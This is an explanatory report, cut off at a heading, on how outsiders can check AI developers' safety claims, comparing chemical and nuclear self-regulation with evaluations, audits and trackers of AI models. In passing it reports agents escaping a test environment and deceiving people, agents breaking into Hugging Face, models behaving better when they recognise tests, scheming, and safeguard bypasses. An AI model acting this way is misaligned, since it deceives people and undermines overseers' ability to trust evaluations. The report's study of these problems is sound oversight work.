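The main American trade association for chemical companies created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after several disasters had damaged the industry's reputation. The worst was the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the programme had no outside inspectors.

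The codes required companies to have programmes but let them choose their own targets. One code called for continuing reductions in waste, which a company could achieve by using less office paper. Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

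King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made companies cleaner. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. When the programme began, its members were dirtier than comparable companies. They then improved no faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but King and Lenox are cautious about this result because it could have been due to chance once they allowed for lasting differences between companies.

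The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. A typical member could therefore have reported a large, real improvement and credited the programme. Only a comparison with non-members could show that companies outside the programme had done at least as well.

King and Lenox found that a code which relied on self-assessment failed to speed up improvement. They did not compare the signed self-assessments with the facts, so their study doesn't show that members exaggerated. Companies also reported the emissions data themselves, and members may have looked dirtier because they counted more carefully. The programme may also have helped with things the study did not measure, such as emergency planning.

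The association later replaced its codes with a new management system and required members to follow a security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

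### Nuclear operators inspecting each other

American nuclear operators took self-regulation much further. In 1979, after an accident at the Three Mile Island power station damaged reactor fuel, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

A team of 15 to 20 people inspects each plant about every two years, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The team includes INPO staff and experienced employees of other operators, and in 2006 the industry lent more than 600 people for such short assignments. The team watches people at work, including control-room staff handling emergencies in a simulator, and compares what it sees with written objectives that often exceed legal requirements. The plant's owner receives a list of strengths and weaknesses and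 must commit to specific corrections, which the next team checks.

INPO also grades each plant. For a 1983 workshop, it gave each chief executive a set of indicators for every plant, including a judgement of overall performance. This developed into a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced), which INPO gives privately to the chief executive of the plant's owner. INPO keeps its reports confidential because it believes employees would speak less frankly if outsiders could read them. According to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, all plants now report the same performance data, so operators can still compare themselves with the rest of the industry.

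Bad evaluation results can cost an operator money because they affect what INPO members pay for insurance, according to INPO's chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's government regulator. The operators' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can read INPO's reports and checks them for problems that could affect whether it can insure a member. If an operator ignores a serious problem, INPO can go to the operator's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member, but it noted that suspension would make insurance harder to get.

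Plants improved greatly under this system. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. However, INPO supplied these figures, and there was no comparison group because every operator had joined. The NRC also regulated the same plants throughout, and operators earned more when their plants ran without interruption.

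The inspections have also missed or failed to prevent some problems. In 2002, INPO warned its members about serious damage to the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which INPO blamed partly on a poor safety culture. Nobody has published a comparison of operators' self-ratings with INPO's grades, so the evidence that peer review corrects inflated self-ratings is indirect.

Like Gujarat's old auditors, INPO is paid by the companies it inspects, and their chief executives sit on its board. But an operator can't dismiss INPO and hire a more lenient inspector. Each operator also has a reason to want its rivals inspected strictly, since an accident at one plant would damage them all. King and Lenox also point to the government's role. INPO has twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

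### Telling companies only where they rank

A cheaper approach would be to tell companies how they rank and rely on embarrassment to make them improve. None of these cases tests that approach alone. Responsible Care comes closest, because the association held thousands of meetings where leading companies could identify those that lagged, and it considered shaming its best means of pressure. Its members still improved no faster than other companies. But the association relied on members' self-reports, so it may have shamed the wrong companies.

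Feedback and warnings also did little to correct people's self-ratings in the experiments by Moore and Healy and by Pronin and colleagues. But neither experiment gave people a verified rank and then asked them to rate themselves again on the same task, so it remains unclear whether that would correct their ratings.

Publishing a rank can also make inflation worse. Han and colleagues cite research finding that after Medicare released its star ratings, one-star nursing homes lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6%. This gave homes more reason to improve their care, but also to exaggerate the parts that nobody checked.

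### The conditions for a check to work

The table compares the five arrangements on the conditions that seem to matter.

| Condition | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Nursing homes' self-reports | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the checker | The plant | A central pool | No checker | No checker | All operators, through dues |
| Who chooses the checker | The plant | A random draw | No checker | No checker | INPO |
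| Access | Scheduled visits | Scheduled visits and surprise re-checks | None for the self-reported parts | None | Staff, plant and simulator exercises |
| Known standard | Legal limits | Legal limits | Published star system | Companies' own targets | Written objectives, which experienced peers apply |
| Repetition | Three visits a year | Three visits a year, with 20% of readings repeated | Regular self-reports | Yearly self-assessment | About every two years |
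| Consequences | Penalties on paper, but the regulator distrusted the audits | Heavy penalties for the worst polluters | Higher profits for more stars | Gentle pressure | Insurance costs, peer pressure and the regulator |
| Result | Audits overstated compliance by 29 points | Audits overstated compliance by about 5 points | About 6% of suspect records flagged | Members improved no faster | Large improvement, but no comparison group |

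Who chooses the checker may matter more than who pays. The operators pay for INPO, but none of them can replace it. If each could hire its own peer reviewers, the grades would probably become too favourable, as Gujarat's audits did. Funding checks from a central pool or compulsory dues can work as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result.

Repeating an assessment does little unless someone verifies it. Chemical companies assessed themselves every year, and Gujarat's plants had three audit visits a year under the old rules. Attaching consequences to an unverified report can do harm, because it increases the reward for a false one, as may have happened in nursing homes. In Gujarat, the threat of losing a certificate did not keep auditors honest until someone began to repeat their readings.

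The Gujarat trial corrected reports about a fixed standard, so it is evidence about overestimation. A checker can correct overplacement only if it has the same measurements from every company, as INPO has from its members. King and Lenox also needed comparable data on non-members to judge Responsible Care.

### How far this applies to AI developers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries or countries, and AI developers differ from textile plants in important ways. The method should transfer best to claims that others can check by repeating a test. If a developer reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests in a particular test, a second team could run the same test on the same version of the model. An outside body could assign that team at random, pay it from a common fund and have a third team repeat a fifth of its work. Proposals for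 AI audits could include these features, though few organisations have the skills to serve as evaluators. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex clients.

Repeating a test would expose a false result, but it wouldn't show whether the test was badly chosen. In Gujarat, everyone agreed on what to measure, and the colleges used the same methods as the auditors. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer, so two honest teams could get the same reassuring result and both be wrong. Gujarat's remedy was also designed for auditors who knew the truth or could easily have found it, so it may do much less to correct honest mistakes.

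INPO's example suggests that outside checks can start before anyone has agreed on numerical limits. Its objectives are broad, and its inspectors rely on judgement. But they have spent years running similar nuclear plants, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than today's. AI also changes much faster. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 within about seven months, so a visit every two years would miss most of a developer's releases.

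Competition is another obstacle. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, which made it easier for them to open their plants to each other's staff. AI developers compete directly for customers and researchers, and would be revealing valuable secrets to their rivals. INPO has met the same reluctance among start-ups that design new kinds of reactor, and Gallier reports that it is drafting confidentiality agreements with some of them. Antitrust law could also limit how far AI developers may punish each other, as it did for the chemical companies. However, two of the conditions that helped INPO also hold for AI. There are only a few leading developers, and a disaster at one would probably bring stricter regulation for all of them.

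Disasters are too rare to show which AI developers are careful. King and Lenox measured emissions rather than accidents because most plants have no accident in a given year, however carefully they are run. The nuclear industry counts smaller events that could lead to something worse, and aims to halve their number within ten years. AI developers could count attempts by models to get around safeguards or cases in which monitoring failed. Outsiders would need to check the count, because poor monitoring would lower it.

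Delayed harm also weakens penalties. A plant in Gujarat that exceeded the limit tenfold could lose its electricity soon after an inspection, whereas a weakness in an AI model might not cause damage until years after release, if ever. A regulator that waited for the damage would give developers little reason to report accurately. Regulators would therefore have to penalise inaccurate reports, which requires someone with enough access to show that a report is wrong.

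## Testing by independent evaluators, governments and rival developers

How likely an outsider is to show that a developer's report is wrong depends largely on what the developer lets them see. Access can range from using an ordinary account on the public product to working inside the company, and each level lets outsiders find different mistakes.

### What evaluators can check at each level of access

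Anyone can test a public model. If Larch, the invented developer, says its model refuses 98% of requests for help with weapons, an evaluator can open an account and send similar requests. The evaluator can also send them to rivals' models, so public access is well suited to checking how developers compare. But customers are already using the model by then, and the evaluator may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that Larch could switch off.

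An evaluator who tests a model before release can report problems while the developer can still fix them. METR, a Berkeley non-profit, published summaries of such tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to METR's *Updates*. The developer decides when this testing can start, and a short test will probably miss rare failures. If a model does something seriously harmful in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing it.

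Outside evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards to test a developer's claim that the model is too weak to help build a weapon, because the ordinary version may refuse a task it could do. Testing the version without safeguards also shows what would happen if the safeguards failed.

The most direct way to catch self-promotion is to give an evaluator internal documents, so that they can compare the company's private evidence with its public conclusions. Staff can explain what the documents leave out and let the evaluator try internal systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported similar findings after three weeks at OpenAI. Testing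 a public model could not have revealed these weaknesses.

These exercises don't show which company monitors its agents better, because the number of vulnerabilities found depends on how skilled the attackers are and how much of the system they can reach. Testing with deep access is therefore better for correcting a developer's overestimation of its own practices, and testing through public access is better for correcting its overplacement relative to peers.

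### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. They published the results simultaneously in August, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported. The tests used simulated situations to see whether a model would help with misuse, flatter the user, sabotage work or try to preserve itself. The companies turned off some safeguards for the tests, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's account.

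Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic found a severely misaligned model. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved worse than comparable Claude models, especially by cooperating more readily with harmful requests.

OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following a developer's standing instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Models that reason before answering had both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming in its tests. OpenAI also found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes, a result that could be counted in favour of either company.

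Neither account simply favoured its publisher's own models. Anthropic reported that a rival's model had beaten its flagship, so its claim three months later that its newer model ranked first is somewhat more credible. Still, each company chose its own tests, which probably suited its own models better. Each also knew the other was about to publish, which may have discouraged both harsh criticism and boasting.

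The exercise was a pilot, and Anthropic's later comparison for Opus 4.5 was one-way. If five developers each tested all five companies' models, an outsider could use the 25 scores to see whether each company did better on its own tests than on its rivals'. Those scores would be close to the matched data needed to measure overplacement, at least for model behaviour.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

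Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them since October 2025. For the first review, METR received the unredacted report and a critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was low and judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. But according to a summary by PulseAugur, METR was concerned that the model might recognise tests, which would weaken them, and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

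The next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed in May but judged that the report did not contain enough evidence to establish this. With that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Evidence that had emerged since the model's release persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

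METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees because the model had reached the top of most of its automated tests. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a small error in the company's favour. METR also criticised the survey's framing and its coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

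In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that misaligned models posed little risk of catastrophe as of July 15, 2026. They agreed that the risk was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. A Japanese journalist, 春夏冬 (2026), describes these findings in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

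This is a significant correction, even though the reviewers left the rating unchanged. If weak models are the reason for the low risk, the company deserves less credit for it, and the risk will rise as the models improve. The private version of the report also contained real examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker and two routes to sabotage were more likely than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the passages it had removed.

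November's reviews found a smaller gap between private and public statements. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out its uncertainty, so the error is closest to overprecision.

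In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR independently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures are compatible, because someone can write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for a training run. But an evaluator who had only the polls could easily have overestimated the company's progress.

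METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all four of its 2026 reviews, though it disputed much of the reasoning. The conclusion may have been right each time or, more worryingly, METR may be too close to the company. The reviews don't show which is true, because METR has not yet published one in which it judged the risk to be high and Anthropic disagreed.

### Six evaluators inside the company

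On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This lets them watch training and safeguards in operation before a model is finished. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and, in most cases, details of its models' architecture. It also requires the six to keep their work separate from the rest of METR, which also works with rival developers.

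Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories defined in advance, such as sensitive intellectual property. It has the final say on what falls into these categories. 春夏冬 notes that METR may state publicly what access it received, so readers depend on METR to tell them if a redaction has changed the overall impression.

Two reviews from the same autumn show how such terms can affect what evaluators publish. For the October review of misalignment, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after the company's comments. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the details could help other developers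 move faster.

The difference probably comes more from what METR saw than from the company's attitude. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal risk report. The November team also saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and spoke to researchers. An evaluator with more access learns more but can publish a smaller share of it, so the public has to take more on trust. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had affected evidence behind its findings, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgement.

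Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had already rejected this comparison in September, when Amodei proposed the plan. He argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company could revoke. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argued that an accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside.

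The October terms partly answer this objection, since Anthropic gave up its veto, but METR still lacks a bank examiner's authority. A bank can't turn its examiners away, whereas Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily. METR's published criticism is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to criticize only as much as the company will tolerate.

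Money creates a similar pressure. Anthropic said in its announcement that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is less likely than a small consultancy to need a developer's fees. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it model access and usage credits, according to METR. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work, which puts Accenture in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old rules. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, 春夏冬 reports, but neither arrangement exists yet.

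SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has narrower access. It reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report as a trial, for which it received the unedited text and 110 pages of supporting material. Anthropic also answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk from new ones.

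### Arrangements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's September plan by saying OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders have already done some work inside OpenAI, such as the three-week test of its monitoring. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR briefly investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

Google DeepMind's closest equivalent is a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents inside a company could deliberately cause harm there. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about how they controlled their agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR had more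 direct access and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had before, and that it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

In the pilot, METR saw private evidence from four rival developers within the same few weeks, as a fair comparison requires. But it put its analysis into a separate private report for each company, and each company approved which of its own non-public evidence could be published. A company with more to hide could have withheld more, so the public version is not a reliable basis for ranking the four.

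### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. Under earlier names, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released in late 2024. Google said it had given the UK institute early access to Gemini 3 in 2025.

Some of these tests have led to fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The British institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse.

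The institutes have also compared models with each other. The British institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. But experts needed about ten minutes to do this for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A developer could therefore have been right to claim that its safeguards were much stronger than a rival's, but still wrong to suggest that experts could not get past them.

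Governments may have an interest in how developers rank on safety. In 2025 the American centre reported that agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. The finding may well be accurate, but the centre is part of the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. A matching result from another country's institute would be more convincing.

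Testing can be dangerous. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation by the British institute in which agents escaped their test environment, invented human identities and used them to deceive people. Outside evaluators therefore need containment as strong as a developer's.

### Trackers that run the same tests on many models

Public trackers come closest to a continuous check on how developers rank. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models by early December 2026, based on 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. The table shows results for three models from November. The misuse columns give the chance that a single attempt to get help with a weapon succeeds, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks on which an agent cheated.

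| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

OpenAI's two models beat Gemini 4 Neon on all three measures, which would support a claim that they are safer in these respects, but not that either is safe. A low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker a good chance of succeeding. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone attacking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards would have an even chance of succeeding after about 50 attempts, compared with about 12 for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may close the attacker's account first.

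One model's result is also weak evidence about its developer's other models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan tested six days before Neon, cheated on 18.6% of tasks, more than twice Neon's rate. In a public competition that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, while NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. But OpenAI had shelved another model from the same generation as Terra, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not do well enough in alignment tests.

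Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes to people who attack models in its competitions, and it doesn't tell them which model they are attacking. It also has ties to the industry it grades. For example, Anthropic relied on a Gray Swan benchmark for one of its claims about Opus 4.5.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, released on December 1, 2026, combines five evaluations of whether a model refuses harmful requests and still answers similar harmless ones (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but including harmless ones prevents a model that refuses everything from ranking first. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation.

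Artificial Analysis launched the index alongside a list of risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from about two dozen other organisations, including Gray Swan, Hugging Face and the developers AI21 and NAVER. These partners also helped to identify the harms that the index covers. Several of them train models, so they have an interest in what the index measures. A company could improve its ranking by steering the index towards harms that its models already handle well.

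The index tests closed models through their makers' own services, but runs open-weight models without any added safety filters. This reflects what a malicious user could do with each, but it also means the comparison is partly between a complete product and a bare model. Mistral made a similar complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, raised a related problem with AI agents, according to EconoTimes. The software around a model can change the results so much that a weaker model with better software may outperform a stronger one.

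### Models that recognise tests

All this testing relies on models behaving the same way when nobody is testing them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

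Recognising a test also changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, worked with OpenAI to train o3 not to act covertly. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and when the researchers made it less aware that it was being tested, it acted covertly more often. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the model behaving better when it thought it was being tested.

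Models' ability to recognise tests can distort their ranking as well as their scores. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of tasks they take to be real and never in tasks they recognise as tests. If the first recognises 20% of the tests and the second 80%, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 8% and 2%. The second will appear to misbehave a quarter as often, although the two would behave identically in use.

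Training can have a similar effect even when a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether a developer has made its model safer or just taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. She also doubts that outsiders can yet "verify" or "audit" much, because companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that a test could clearly confirm or refute.

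Evaluators can partly avoid these problems by studying what models do in real work. This is a strong argument for access like METR's at Anthropic, since an evaluator inside the company may be able to read records of internal use.

### AI judges that favour their own answers

Evaluators who run thousands of tests can't read every transcript, so they often have another model do the scoring. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared model judges with human judges. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges gave them, and an early Claude model favoured its own answers by about 25 points. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure that models generally do.

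Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They trained models to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries. Both studies concern the quality of a model's own writing, so an evaluator should test whether Claude would be equally lenient towards another Claude model that had deceived a user, rather than assume it.

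Using judges from several companies, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5, helps only the companies that supply the judges. Suppose judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each add 6 points to the score of any model from their own company. Averaging the three judges' scores raises models from all three companies by 2 points, so their order stays the same. A model from Meta gains nothing, so it looks 2 points worse than it should compared with the others. To detect this, an evaluator could have people score a random sample of the transcripts without knowing which company made each model, then check whether any judge gave its own company's models higher scores than the people did.

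## Audits, disclosure laws and liability for safety claims

A developer's models can do well in every outside test even if its security is too weak to stop a thief from copying them, or its managers routinely overrule staff who want to delay a release. Finding these problems requires examining the company as well as its models.

### How an audit of a whole developer would work

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors check whether a developer's claims are true and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms that develop as people use chatbots, such as emotional dependence. For each risk, auditors would examine the models, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions.

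The plan covers the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A developer may guard its public model well but run a riskier one internally. It may also add a tool or loosen a filter after the audit. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that Larch's public model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, but Larch has also sold a bank a version with weaker filters that refuses only 60%. Anyone who applies the 98% figure to everything Larch sells will overestimate the company's safety.

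Auditors would read test records, incident reports and records of decisions, and interview staff. They would also check how the company had used its computing power, since a large amount unaccounted for could mean that it had trained a model it didn't disclose. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it.

The paper describes four levels of assurance. The costs are its own rough estimates.

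| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some filters switched off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Several months | Samples of test logs, records of decisions, past incidents, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
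| 3: high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't see. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, which would expose a developer that had published only its best results. In January 2026, the paper described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible, and recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

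An audit's assurance level describes how far a reader can trust the auditor's conclusion, but people could easily mistake a high level for a good result. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a developer that advertised its "level 3 audit" without the findings would be telling customers very little about its safeguards.

To keep auditors independent, the paper proposes that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that payment never depend on the result, and that people wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. Auditors should also avoid depending on one client. In other fields, getting more than 10 or 15% of fees from one client may count as a threat to a firm's independence. That limit would be hard to meet in AI auditing, because a firm whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get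 20% from each. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, and calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate developers or insure AI companies. These organisations would gain work if audits became common, which is a reason to check the paper's cost estimates against real contracts. But it doesn't weaken the argument that a finding about one model can mislead.

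### Checking whether a developer follows its own framework

A narrower review would check only whether a company does what its safety framework promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines the choices a company would face with such a review.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that accounting firms and AI evaluators work together on compliance reviews. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of checking compliance but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared. Homewood and colleagues also warn against hiring a firm that sells the developer other services, which could rule out some accounting and consulting firms that advise on AI.

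Evidence ranges from organisation charts and board minutes to internal reports, staff interviews and tests of the models. Charts and minutes are easy and safe to share, but they show only how a company intends to behave. A reviewer has to watch people work or trace a decision from start to finish to see what the company actually does.

The reviewer also has to turn vague promises into yes-or-no tests that a company can fail. If a company promises to keep the safety argument for a model accurate after release, for example, the reviewer could ask whether two named employees are responsible for this, whether the company reviews the threats every quarter, and whether the team meets after each release. Without such tests, a company could satisfy a phrase such as "may also solicit external expert input" by doing nothing.

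The company then decides what to publish, which can range from nothing to a detailed report with planned corrections. In the most modest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads high-level documents and the company announces that a review took place. Customers might take this as proof of good practice, so the review could make self-promotion worse.

Reviews can also be wrong. A reviewer may clear a company that has broken its promises in order to keep a large client, or may wrongly accuse a company because they lack information. Employees may hold back what they know because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, expect nothing to change, or own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear instructions about what staff may disclose.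 They also cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers, so an outsider may sometimes hear more than those managers do. Their evidence on both points comes from other industries and from experiments.

Even an accurate compliance review can miss a lot, because it checks a developer against promises the developer wrote. Suppose a reviewer finds that a developer keeps 12 of its 20 commitments. The developer deletes the other eight, and next year's reviewer reports full compliance. If the developer rates itself fully compliant, it is now correct, though its conduct hasn't changed. Only a reviewer assessing whether the framework is adequate would object to the deletions.

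### Audits so far

*Frontier AI Auditing* concluded that the kind of audit it proposes did not yet exist in December 2025. It counted METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest level 1 audits, and also mentioned an outside review of OpenAI's safety work before the release of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. In its 2026 reviews of Anthropic, METR agreed that risk was low but found weaknesses in the company's evidence. These reviews had some features of level 2, such as the use of internal documents and staff interviews, but each covered a particular risk rather than the whole company.

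Developers have accepted narrower checks too. By 2025 Anthropic held an outside certificate for its information security management, and OpenAI had committed to third-party audits of its security controls. Anthropic and G42 had also promised to commission reviews of whether they follow their frameworks.

### What the laws require

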